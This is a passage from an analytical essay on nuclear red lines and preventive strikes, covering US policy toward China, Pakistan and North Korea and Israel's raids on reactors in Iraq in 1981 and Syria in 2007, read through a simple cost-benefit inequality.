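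President Johnson's senior advisers met on 15 September. According to McGeorge Bundy's memorandum, published in Burr and Richelson's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001), they opposed unprovoked military action by the United States alone. They preferred to let the test take place, and would consider attacking the plants only if war broke out for some other reason. Johnson agreed, and let them approach the Soviet government once more. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against the Soviet Union or the United States. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

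The project was almost certainly real, so q in the strike inequality was close to 1. L, the expected loss from a Chinese bomb, changed most between Kennedy's alarm and Johnson's decision. Suppose that a strike would reduce the programme's chance of success by 0.4 (r) and that its cost (C) would be 30. If L is 100, the expected benefit is 40 and a strike is worthwhile. Reducing L to 50 cuts the benefit to 20, which is less than the cost. Poor intelligence made the true value of r even lower than 0.4, and C remained high without Soviet help. Johnson was also running for election in November as the candidate of peace.

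Accepting the bomb did Johnson little harm because nobody had publicly called it intolerable. His officials could even prepare the world for it. On 29 September the State Department announced that a test might be near and pointed out that China was far from having the means to deliver a bomb. On the day of the test, in a statement reproduced by the National Security Archive, Johnson said that the government had known about the programme for some time. Two years earlier Kennedy had wished aloud that he had said he didn't care about missiles in Cuba, and Johnson was able to say something close to that about the Chinese bomb.

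### Pakistan's 5 per cent limit

In Pakistan's case, the American president did set a limit, but he did so privately and hinted that the penalty would be a loss of aid. By 1979 the Carter administration had concluded that it could not reverse Pakistan's enrichment programme. That December the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the route for American arms to the Afghan resistance. In January 1980 the American defence secretary told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that the United States would set the nuclear issue aside for the time being.

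President Reagan's government gave Pakistan a large aid package, including F-16 fighter-bombers, hoping that a well-armed Pakistan would feel less need for a nuclear weapon. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* shows how soon evidence against this hope appeared. In July 1982 Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, with proof that Pakistani agents were buying bomb components abroad. Zia denied everything. Walters reported that Zia either did not know the facts or was the "most superb and patriotic liar" he had ever met. That December Reagan told Zia in person that Pakistan must not assemble or test a nuclear device, pass on the technology, violate international safeguards or extract plutonium outside inspection.

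This list did not mention uranium enrichment, the route Pakistan was taking to a bomb. In 1984 Zia told the American ambassador that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5 per cent. American officials wanted him to put this in writing but disagreed about what to threaten if he broke his word, as Burr (2015) recounts in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*. The Pentagon preferred to warn of the "gravest impact" on relations. Kenneth Adelman, who now ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted an explicit threat to end aid, because with vaguer wording Zia might think he could stockpile weapons and keep receiving aid.

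Reagan's letter of 12 September 1984 left the threat implicit. He thanked Zia for his assurances, in a passage quoted by The Express Tribune (2015), and wrote that enrichment above 5 per cent would have "the same significance" as the activities he had already ruled out, with the same implications for American security assistance. The ambassador's draft talking points mentioned no penalty either, but they offered American help in deterring an Indian attack on Pakistan's nuclear plants if Pakistan moved towards accepting inspections.

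Zia's reply in November denied any intention to make a bomb but did not mention the 5 per cent limit. Some officials proposed holding back a shipment of Sidewinder missiles until he gave a better answer. In March 1985 the administration told Congress that it would send Pakistan 500 of the missiles.

By June 1986 Adelman was reporting that Pakistan was enriching uranium beyond 5 per cent, to levels high enough for one or more bombs. He wanted to make Zia choose between the aid and the enrichment programme, and thought Zia might well choose the aid. The CIA had concluded almost the opposite in September 1985. It expected that if aid stopped, Zia would reduce his support for the Afghan resistance and speed up work on the bomb. If the CIA was right, the penalty would have made a Pakistani bomb more likely, and r would have been below zero.

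Congress had meanwhile set a different condition. Under the Pressler amendment of 1985, Pakistan could receive aid only if the president certified each year that it did not possess a nuclear device. Pakistan could therefore produce the material for a bomb and keep the aid, as long as nobody concluded that it had assembled one. Reagan made this certification in 1986 and 1987. His officials feared that if Pakistan admitted what its programme was for, he could no longer do so and the aid would have to stop. The United States therefore had a reason not to learn that Pakistan had crossed the limit Congress had set.

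Competing interests mostly explain why the United States tolerated Pakistan's programme. C, the cost of acting, included losing the supply line to the Afghan resistance. The timing of the penalty supports this explanation, since President George H. W. Bush declined to certify Pakistan in October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989. The evidence had also grown stronger by then, so the end of the war may not be the whole explanation. Aid stopped, but Pakistan already had what it needed, and it tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, two weeks after India did.

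### North Korea and the guns facing Seoul

President Clinton was much more explicit about North Korea. On 7 November 1993, when a television interviewer asked whether he would allow it to build a nuclear bomb, he answered that "North Korea cannot be allowed to develop a nuclear bomb" (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1993). Asked about a strike like Israel's on an Iraqi reactor, he declined to discuss options. He referred instead to his stern statement in Korea that July, which warned that North Korea's use of nuclear weapons would mean the end of the country. That threat applied to the use of nuclear weapons, whereas his November answer ruled out possessing them.

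Clinton may already have been too late, since the CIA director, James Woolsey, had told Congress in February 1993 that North Korea might have enough material for one bomb, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Clinton Must Press Ahead to End North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Threat*. The suspected source was fuel that North Korea had removed from its Yongbyon reactor in 1989 without inspectors present. In an interview printed in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994), Clinton said that North Korea now accepted inspection of its future activities but still refused to account for the 1989 fuel.

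In the spring of 1994 North Korea prepared to unload the Yongbyon reactor again, and the fuel now held enough plutonium for about six bombs. The defence secretary, William Perry, ordered a plan to destroy the site with precision-guided conventional weapons. Ashton Carter, then an assistant secretary of defence, recalled in Harvard Magazine's *The Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003) that the planners were confident a strike would collapse the reactor and entomb the plutonium. Few preventive strikes have had such a high expected r, but it was high only for material at Yongbyon, and any plutonium that North Korea had extracted from the 1989 fuel could have been anywhere.

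Carter told PBS that the United States held back because even a surgical strike would have had wider consequences. North Korea kept about a million men near the border and had thousands of artillery pieces trained on Seoul. According to Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea*, Perry and Carter spent much of the first half of 1994 preparing for a war as well as a strike, and planned to mobilise hundreds of thousands of American troops. Former president Jimmy Carter (2002) described a general consensus that the United States and South Korea would win, but that severe damage to Seoul was almost inevitable.

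The inequality therefore failed because of C, most of which would have fallen on an ally. It also compares a strike only with doing nothing, but Clinton gained a third choice in June 1994, when Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang, the North Korean capital, and brought back an offer to freeze the programme. In the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production and later dismantle its existing plants in return for fuel oil, economic cooperation and two modern power reactors. Alvarez (2020), who worked on securing the spent fuel, describes the first task as storing some 8,000 highly radioactive rods under international inspection.

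The deal put off the question of the 1989 fuel. The Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* argues that this was the right priority, because punishing North Korea for past violations would have given it more reason to build a bomb while the working reactor went on producing plutonium. Such punishment would also have undercut the assurance that a freeze depended on. The freeze on plutonium lasted eight years. It is hard to tell how much of it was due to the threat of force and how much to the inducements, because North Korea faced both at once.

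### "We will not tolerate" and "It won't happen"

The Agreed Framework collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium. The United States stopped its fuel oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and began to extract plutonium from the stored fuel rods.

In May 2003 President George W. Bush and the South Korean president, Roh Moo-hyun, said in a joint statement that they would "not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea". A few weeks earlier, North Korean negotiators had told American officials in Beijing that their country already had them. If that was true, Bush was demanding that North Korea give up weapons it possessed, and he set no deadline. North Korea's artillery still faced Seoul, much of the American army was in Iraq, and Roh opposed the use of force.

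North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Bush called the test unacceptable, but his warning that day was that the United States would hold North Korea "fully accountable" if it transferred nuclear weapons or material to other states or to terrorists. This shifted the limit from having the weapons to passing them on. The new limit had the advantage that North Korea could comply without giving up what it had, but it was hard to enforce. North Korea was then helping Syria to build a reactor, which Israel destroyed the following year. Whether a reactor counted as "nuclear material" was debatable, and the United States imposed no military penalty. In October 2008 it removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism to keep disarmament talks alive.

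The third line concerned missiles. In August 1998 North Korea had fired one over Japan without warning, which the Belfer Center's *Crisis Last Time* says led to heated calls in Washington and Tokyo. On 1 January 2017 its leader, Kim Jong Un, announced that the country was in the last stage of preparing to test an intercontinental missile. The next day Donald Trump, then president-elect, wrote on Twitter that North Korea claimed to be close to a nuclear weapon that could reach parts of the United States, and added, "It won't happen!" North Korea tested intercontinental missiles twice in July, its most powerful nuclear device in September, and another intercontinental missile in November. The November missile flew high enough to suggest that on a normal path it could reach any part of the mainland United States.

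Trump had named no penalty in January, and his words could be read as a prediction. They also left the trigger open to dispute, because a missile with enough range works as a weapon only if its warhead survives re-entry into the atmosphere, and North Korea had not shown that its warheads could. In August he threatened to meet further North Korean threats with "fire and fury", but he did not tie this to a test. He met Kim in Singapore the following June.

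By 2017 two terms of the inequality had changed in ways that weakened the case for a strike. North Korea had scattered its weapons and missiles across many sites, some of them mobile, so r was far lower than at Yongbyon in 1994. C now included the risk of nuclear retaliation against South Korea or Japan. Each time an American president set a limit for North Korea, its programme was more advanced and more dangerous to attack than before.

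### Whether unenforced lines weaken later ones

Adelman warned in 1986 that failing to act would teach Zia that he could "lie to us with impunity". Another official at his agency worried that the American courts' recent leniency towards a Pakistani smuggler of bomb triggers might make it harder to persuade other supplier countries to take tough legal action. Both men assumed that observers judge a government's threats by how it acted on earlier ones.

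Two political scientists dispute this. Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) starts from the psychological finding that people tend to explain behaviour they dislike by the other person's character, and behaviour they welcome by the circumstances. When a state backs down, its adversary welcomes the retreat and attributes it to circumstances, so the adversary does not assume that the state will back down again. But allies who feel let down may well decide that the state is unreliable. Mercer tested the argument on crises between the European powers before the First World War.

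Daryl Press argues in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders judge a threat by whether the other side has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. His best evidence comes from the Berlin crises. From 1958 Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines for the Western powers to leave the city and then let them pass. American and British officials still took him more seriously over time, because Soviet nuclear strength was growing, so the broken threats had not destroyed his credibility.

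A later study, *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) by Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, found more support for Adelman's view. Across a large set of international disputes, they found that states which had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. They also explain that studies of crises might miss this effect because a government that takes its rival's reputation seriously may never start a crisis, and one that does start a crisis has already taken that reputation into account. Their evidence is statistical, however, and states that back down may also differ from others in ways that invite challenges.

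North Korea's case doesn't settle whether failing to enforce one red line weakens the next. Kim Jong Un had seen two American presidents draw lines against a North Korean bomb and then not attack, which might have encouraged him to ignore the third president's line. But he could have made the same decision based only on the artillery he had aimed at Seoul and his growing arsenal.

Taiwan is more informative because it had watched from close by as the United States accepted China's bomb, and its president had demanded an attack on the Chinese plants. If that experience had taught Taiwan's leaders that Washington would tolerate new nuclear powers, they should have resisted American pressure over their own secret programme. Instead, they gave way in the 1970s and again in 1988. Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*, the subject of a review forum by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), argues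 that American threats of sanctions worked when the target depended heavily on the United States and had good reason to expect the penalty, either because Congress had written it into law or because Washington had already imposed it. Pakistan also depended on American aid, but Congress had waived one law that would have stopped the aid, and the president could satisfy another with a yearly certificate.

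Miller also finds that China's test made American policy stricter. Officials had seriously considered letting some allies have nuclear weapons, but after 1964 they feared that one new nuclear power would lead to another, and they moved towards opposing any new nuclear power. Andrew Coe, one of the reviewers, thinks that Miller exaggerates this fear and gives too little weight to Soviet cooperation, but agrees that American sanctions have been effective.

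This evidence favours Press and Mercer when the next target is a different country in a different position. The argument that backing down does lasting damage is stronger when the same two governments face each other again, as Adelman feared with Zia. But even if Press is entirely right, a retreat can do harm in another way. A government that watched the United States hold back from North Korea could have concluded, without thinking Washington weak, that a country able to devastate an American ally is safe from attack, and that it should build up that ability before anyone draws a line.

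## Israel's Begin doctrine: Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

Iraq had no such protection in 1981. It shared no border with Israel, had no missiles that could reach it and was fighting a war with Iran. On 7 June Israeli aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor outside Baghdad, and the next day the Israeli government announced that it would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against its people. This policy became known as the Begin doctrine, after the prime minister, Menachem Begin. In 2007 Israel destroyed a second reactor, in Syria, but did not admit it for more than ten years.

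### A French reactor outside Baghdad

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty from the start, but by 1971 it was considering nuclear weapons because it feared Israel had them. According to Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), Iraq first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused but agreed in 1975 to sell a 70-megawatt research reactor cooled by ordinary water, a type that makes plutonium much less efficiently. The French called it Osirak and the Iraqis Tammuz 1. Italy supplied "hot cells", shielded rooms where technicians could extract plutonium from irradiated uranium.

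Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, gave Israel good reason for suspicion in September 1975, when he publicly called the reactor purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon", whatever its declared purpose. But the reactor was legal, and Iraq had accepted IAEA inspection of all its nuclear activities.

French officials told the United States about secret technical measures against military use of Osirak, according to the National Security Archive's account, reprinted by Shafaq News as *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021). One measure was to irradiate the highly enriched fuel before delivery, which makes it dangerous to handle and so harder to divert to a bomb. It is unclear whether anyone told the Israelis. If nobody did, Israel was deciding whether to attack without some of the best evidence against attacking.

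### Warnings meant for Paris and Washington

Israel spent more than six years trying to stop the project by other means. Peter Ford (2005), in *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, lists more than a dozen approaches to France alone, beginning with a visit by the foreign minister in April 1975. In 1977 and 1978 the Israeli ambassador asked France to substitute Caramel, a new low-enriched fuel that was useless for a bomb. France answered that the fuel was untested and that Iraq had not agreed to it. Israel also sounded out Iran, then still under the Shah. An Iranian official knew about the Iraqi project but would not help raise the alarm, for fear of drawing attention to similar Iranian plans.

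On 6 April 1979, explosions damaged the reactor cores at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French coast, shortly before they were due to be shipped. In June 1980, Yahya al-Meshad, an Egyptian scientist working for Iraq, was murdered in his Paris hotel room, and that August bombs exploded at the Italian firm supplying the hot cells. Historians generally attribute the sabotage in France to Israel. Ford is more cautious about attributing some of the other incidents to Israel, which never claimed responsibility for them.

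Begin's ministers had been debating an attack since 1978. Time's *Attack* (1981) names as opponents deputy prime minister Yigael Yadin and the interior and education ministers, who thought a raid would damage relations with the United States. Others worried about the new peace with Egypt or believed experts who said the reactor was unsuitable for making a bomb. The heads of Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, and of military intelligence also had doubts. Agriculture minister Ariel Sharon and foreign minister Yitzhak Shamir supported Begin, and in October 1980 the cabinet approved the raid by ten votes to six. The government then set and abandoned several dates, including one in May 1981 that it dropped after opposition leader Shimon Peres learned of the plan and wrote to Begin urging him to wait.

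Begin had warned the United States repeatedly in private. Two days after the raid, the American ambassador, Samuel Lewis (1981), reminded Washington of these warnings in *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility*. On 17 July 1980, Begin had asked him to pass on an emotional appeal to President Carter to stop further shipments of enriched uranium before it was too late. Lewis had told his superiors to expect some Israeli action, possibly within six months. When he brought back a reassuring answer in August, Begin replied that Israel did not intend to rely on promises.

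In December Lewis told Begin that the United States had no hard evidence that Iraq meant to build nuclear weapons. But the programme was larger than Iraq seemed to need, and American officials believed it was intended to give Iraq the option of building them. Israeli and American experts differed only slightly over when Iraq might be able to explode a device. They disagreed about what to do, and Lewis warned that an attack would set back the prospects for peace in the Middle East.

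Those conversations stopped when Ronald Reagan replaced Carter. The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* describes how Lewis alerted the incoming team, which lost or dismissed his reports. It suggests that Begin probably took Washington's silence for consent.

Israel said some of this in public. In July 1980 the director general of Begin's office told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that Israel could not wait until an Iraqi bomb fell on it. Israel aimed these warnings mainly at Iraq's suppliers and their ally, the United States. It never publicly told Iraq how to avoid an attack. The requests for Caramel fuel suggest that in the late 1970s Israel might have accepted a less dangerous version of the reactor, although it never offered Iraq such a bargain.

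### The raid and the announcement

Eight American-made F-16s, escorted by F-15s, flew low over Jordan and Saudi Arabia and bombed the reactor in less than two minutes. All of them returned. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Jeffrey Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* (2025).

Israel's deputy defence minister told an American official that the government planned to wait until somebody asked about the raid and then play it down, unless Iraq announced it first. Brooke Kroeger's *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor June 7 1981* reported that week that almost 24 hours passed before the Israeli public heard the news. By then Begin had decided to claim the attack.

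The Government of Israel sent the statement to the UN Security Council in its *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981). Most of the statement justifies the raid, arguing that the reactor was designed to produce atomic bombs and that Iraq would have used them on Israeli cities. Near the end, the government goes beyond the one attack and states a policy: "Under no circumstances will we allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction" against the people of Israel. It adds that it will defend its citizens "in time".

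Begin's declaration was a warning to whoever might next try to develop nuclear weapons, since the Osirak reactor was already in ruins. Unlike Kennedy, who drew his line over Cuba first and then had to work out how to enforce it, Begin announced his only after enforcing it, when nobody could doubt that Israel was able and willing to carry out such a threat.

The statement did not define an enemy or specify how far a country had to go before it was developing a weapon. It covered all weapons of mass destruction, but in practice Israeli governments have treated the doctrine as a ban on nuclear weapons. Syria built up a large chemical arsenal in the following years, and Israel did not bomb it. The statement also did not specify how a state could make itself safe. Iraq had been a treaty member under inspection, so a future enemy could not assume that inspectors would protect it.

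The Israeli government had learned that the reactor would start up in early July or early September 1981, and said it attacked before then because bombing a "hot" reactor would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who inspected the wreckage in December 1982, disputed the fallout claim. But if Israeli ministers believed it, the startup date was their deadline whether or not Iraq had decided to make a bomb, and they would have to attack years before one could exist.

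Amos Yadlin, who flew one of the F-16s and later headed Israeli military intelligence, describes the resulting dilemma in *The Begin Doctrine* (2018), published by the Israeli research institute INSS. An early attack is feasible but hard to justify to other countries, and by the time they might accept it, the reactor is running and the opportunity has gone.

Yadlin thinks the apparent reason Begin abandoned the plan to keep quiet was the election due on 30 June, which Begin's party won. Lewis was more cautious, writing that electoral considerations "were not totally absent". He suspected that the timing of the raid also had to do with Syria, which had put anti-aircraft missiles into Lebanon and might take the raid as a warning to remove them. Begin could have had both motives and still been sincere about Iraq, since by Lewis's account he had been saying the same thing in private for almost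 a year.

Begin intended the policy to outlast him. He predicted that the raid would set a precedent for future Israeli governments, according to a CBS News report reproduced by Crooks and Liars.

### Condemnation without much punishment

On 19 June the UN Security Council unanimously passed *Resolution 487 (1981)*, with American support. It strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter and called it a serious threat to the IAEA inspection system. It held that Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to the agency. It also told Israel to refrain from any such acts "or threats thereof", which covered the new doctrine as well as the bombing. The Council imposed no sanctions.

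The first reaction in Washington was alarm. Reagan wrote in his diary that he believed Armageddon was near. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, thought Begin "must have taken leave of his senses", according to *Israeli Attack on Iraq*, a telegram from the British embassy in Washington. American law allowed Israel to use the F-16s only in legitimate self-defence, and Reagan suspended the delivery of six more.

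The Reagan administration's mood began to change within about a week, as Giordana Pulcini and Or Rabinowitz describe in *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* (Wilson Center, 2021). The national security adviser told Reagan that he did not have to decide whether Israel had broken the law and could treat the raid as a political question. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, proposed to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment". At a news conference excerpted in Jewish Virtual Library's *Ronald Reagan Administration*, Reagan repeated his condemnation but said that Israel had reason for concern, since Iraq had never recognised it or signed a ceasefire. The aircraft deliveries resumed within a few months.

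The IAEA's members went further and suspended technical assistance to Israel. In September 1982 they rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials, and the United States walked out in protest. It did not return until February 1983, when Israel's position was secure.

In December 1981 Begin complained to Lewis, in a message printed in JTA's *Text of Begin's Statement* (1981), that the United States had "punished" Israel three times in six months. But the damage to Israel was far smaller than the ministers who opposed the raid had feared. Much of the harm was to the United States. An American intelligence assessment in July 1981 concluded that the attack had hurt American interests by helping Arab radicals and Soviet propagandists. The raid had also embarrassed Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, who had met Begin three days before it and had to deny that he had known about it.

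### Did the raid delay an Iraqi bomb?

For years most American officials and commentators thought the 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor had delayed Iraq's pursuit of a nuclear bomb. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years, and Ford estimates at least five to ten. Dick Cheney, defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israelis for making that war easier. Historians and political scientists have challenged both the claim that Osirak would have given Iraq a bomb and the claim that losing it set Iraq back.

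Reiter reports that the CIA estimated the reactor could make about 1 kilogram of plutonium a year, while the Iraqis estimated 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. The IAEA's rule of thumb is 8 kilograms per bomb, so Iraq would have needed one to eight years to make enough for one. The Congressional Research Service thought 10 to 30 years most likely. All of these figures assume that Iraq could evade the inspectors.

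Iraq would have found it difficult to make enough plutonium for a bomb. Its technicians would have had to move uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. They would also have used more fuel than research required, and France, which supplied the fuel, would have noticed. French technicians were to work at the site until 1989. The fuel was another possible source of bomb material, but France had delivered only about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, less than half the IAEA's benchmark for a bomb.

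These safeguards had weaknesses. Iraq kept the IAEA's inspectors out for some months after Iranian aircraft bombed the site in September 1980. Reiter replies that some French technicians still had access to the fuel then, and that the agency later accounted for all of it. His argument is persuasive against the possibility of a slow, secret diversion, but weaker if Saddam had been willing to expel the foreigners and accept the consequences. Even then, losing its fuel supply would soon have limited what the reactor could produce.

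The evidence about what Iraq did after the raid is better. In September 1981 Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from detention to work on a bomb and eventually run the programme. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and learn to deceive the inspectors. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to scatter and disguise their buildings. Iraq turned to enriching uranium, which it could do in places the inspectors did not visit.

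Reiter writes that Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures may be unreliable. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, gave the same ones on CNN in 2003, and Reiter notes that a former weapons inspector who had co-written an article with Hamza later concluded that Hamza had exaggerated his experiences. In other accounts, the programme also grew considerably, but by less.

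Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on several new Iraqi sources, finds that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Iraq wasted much of the effort, yet ten years later it was close to being able to make a weapon. She and Reiter disagree about the period before the raid. Reiter, relying on Hamza's memoir, writes that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979. Braut-Hegghammer describes the earlier pursuit, in a passage Fields quotes, as "both directionless and disorganized".

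*The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a CIA assessment, called Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor a significant setback that had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions. The Duelfer Report, the American account of Iraq's weapons programmes produced after the 2003 invasion, found that the loss of the reactor had pushed Iraq into a more clandestine enrichment programme by the mid-1980s, as Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) notes. Richard Betts argues in *The Osirak fallacy* that there is no evidence the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear programme at all.

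The main argument that the raid delayed Iraq's programme is that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Reiter describes and rejects Jeremy Tamsett's view that Iraq failed because the raid had forced it to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved too difficult to produce. Reiter answers that Iraqi scientists still had not solved basic problems of weapon design, such as how to shape the explosives that compress the core, and would have needed to solve them with either material. But they were making progress. Jafar expected the centrifuges to produce enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. Then Iraq invaded Kuwait, lost the war that followed, and had to let UN inspectors dismantle the programme.

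Yadlin counts those events in the raid's favour. He accepts that destroying a reactor may delay a determined government by only a few years, but argues that in Iraq and Syria the delay was long enough for wars to intervene and change everything. Iraq never got a bomb, as he says, but the raid did not cause the invasion of Kuwait, and a government planning a strike can't count on its target making such a mistake.

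Part of the disagreement is about the date at which to judge the strike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Iraq had a 10 per cent chance of a bomb by 1991 if the reactor stood and none if Israel destroyed it, but that by 2000 the chance would have been 30 per cent with the reactor and 60 per cent with the secret programme that replaced it. Judged at 1991, r in the strike inequality (the drop in the project's chance of success) would be 0.1, a modest success, but judged at 2000 it would be minus 0.3. Yadlin can point out that the secret programme ended in 1991, while critics can reply that Israel was lucky it did.

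Osirak was a poor and closely watched source of plutonium, and its destruction led Iraq to pursue a bomb harder and in secret. Nobody can know what Saddam would have done with a working reactor by the late 1980s, after years of war with Iran, or whether he would have started a secret programme anyway. The case for the raid is stronger if he would have used the reactor to pursue a bomb, and the raid did less harm if the secret programme was coming regardless. Little evidence supports the confident claim that the raid kept a bomb out of Saddam's hands in 1991.

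### The reactor at al-Kibar

Israel's next target, a reactor at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in Syria's eastern desert, was even harder to detect. Syria, also a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built it secretly with North Korean help. American intelligence later estimated that construction had begun around 2001. The builders disguised the reactor hall as an ordinary large building and left out air defences, which might have given it away. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite pictures but could not tell what it was for.

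In March 2007, according to later press accounts, Mossad agents copied photographs from the computer of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission while he was in Vienna. The pictures, taken inside the building, showed a gas-graphite reactor much like the one at Yongbyon. France had refused to sell Iraq a reactor of this type. In April the head of Mossad took the evidence to the White House.

Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush refused, as he describes in his memoir *Decision Points* (2010). The CIA had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because analysts could find neither the plant Syria would need to extract plutonium nor any work on a warhead. Bush told Olmert that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it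 was a weapons programme. He proposed exposing the reactor and demanding that Syria dismantle it under inspection. Only Dick Cheney, by then vice-president, argued for an American strike.

Bush's decision depended on q, the chance that the project was what it seemed to be. The Iraq war, begun over weapons that did not exist, had made him and his advisers wary of acting on a guess. Olmert had the same evidence but expected a much larger loss, L, if the project succeeded. He also worried that Syria would use a period of diplomacy to start the reactor, and that attacking it after that might spread radiation. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor shortly after midnight on 6 September 2007.

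Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, cleared the ruins within weeks and put up another building on the site. IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli bombs. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The following month its board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in breach of its obligations and report it to the Security Council, which took no action.

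### Enforcement without a claim

This time the Israeli government kept to its plan of silence and did not claim the raid. Military censors stopped Israeli journalists from reporting what they knew unless they quoted foreign sources. Syria complained that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace, and President Bashar al-Assad later said the aircraft had hit an unused military building.

Yadlin, who headed military intelligence in 2007, says the main difficulty that year was avoiding a war after the strike, whereas in 1981 it had been getting past alert Iraqi air defences to the target without in-flight refuelling or precision-guided bombs. Syria bordered Israel, had missiles and chemical weapons, and had gained confidence from the 2006 war in Lebanon, which many in the region saw as a victory for its ally Hezbollah. Israel's silence gave Assad what Yadlin calls "room for denial". If Israel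 did not claim the strike, Assad could deny any significant loss and would not have to retaliate to save face.

Israel's silence after the 2007 strike reduced C in the strike inequality. The audience-cost argument works in reverse in this case, because an attacker's public claim of success makes it embarrassing for the defeated leader to do nothing. Begin could boast with little risk in 1981 because Iraq had few ways of hitting back, and he had an election three weeks away. Boasting would have been riskier for Olmert, who had no election that soon.

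The Syrian raid drew little outcry. Yadlin attributes this partly to Israel's silence and partly to the project itself, which North Korea had supplied and Syria had concealed from the IAEA. He adds that Israel had informed its main allies beforehand. Israel's silence was only one reason for Assad's restraint. He also had good reason to fear losing a war, and admitting what Israel had destroyed would have meant confessing to a breach of the treaty.

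The governments that mattered to Israel soon knew what had happened in 2007, and in April 2008 American intelligence officials publicly described the reactor and Israel's part in destroying it. Israel officially admitted the raid only on 21 March 2018, when Syria was in its seventh year of civil war and Assad was unlikely to start another war over the reactor. The Israeli chief of staff, Gadi Eizenkot, said that the message of 1981 and 2007 was the same, and that it applied to Israel's future enemies too. An Israeli government was again using a past strike to warn the next potential target, which in 2018 was clearly Iran.

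### What the words added

Syria began its reactor about twenty years after Israel bombed Osirak and announced that it would do the same to others, so neither the bombing nor the threat deterred it. Perhaps Assad and his father, who ruled until 2000, doubted that Israel would risk war with a neighbour as well armed as Syria. Or they may have believed the threat but thought they could hide the reactor until it was running. The secrecy fits the second explanation better, though Syria was a treaty member and would have had to hide an undeclared reactor from inspectors anyway.

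Syria's case shows that a state could know about the doctrine and still think a reactor worth the risk. The doctrine may still have deterred other governments from ever starting to build one, since such cases would leave few traces.

The effect of Begin's 1981 statement is also hard to separate from that of the raid itself. Any government considering a reactor would have learned from the bombing alone that Israel could destroy one. Begin added that the raid had not been a special response to Saddam. This was useful information, but it gave other states no way to gain safety by complying. A state that wanted a bomb, or only the option of building one, could conclude that it should hide or protect its programme.

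Begin also hoped the doctrine would bind future Israeli leaders, and Olmert did act as Begin had predicted. Yet Yadlin records long arguments among ministers and officers before both raids. Before ordering the strike, Olmert asked Bush to destroy the Syrian reactor, just as Begin had first pressed France and the United States to stop the Iraqi project. There would have been less to discuss if the doctrine had settled the matter. It probably made inaction harder to defend in Israel, but the photographs and the approaching start-up date would have pushed Olmert toward a strike without it.

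Yadlin observed in 2018 that Israel's enemies had learned from the two raids, and that Iran and Libya had both chosen centrifuges, which are easier to hide and protect than reactors. They also chose centrifuges because a Pakistani smuggling network was offering the technology for sale. *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) points out that when Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, it faced dispersed, fortified sites, many of them deep underground. Iran's scientists also had far more experience than the Iraqis or Syrians had had.

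## Iraq in 2003: enforcement against weapons that did not exist

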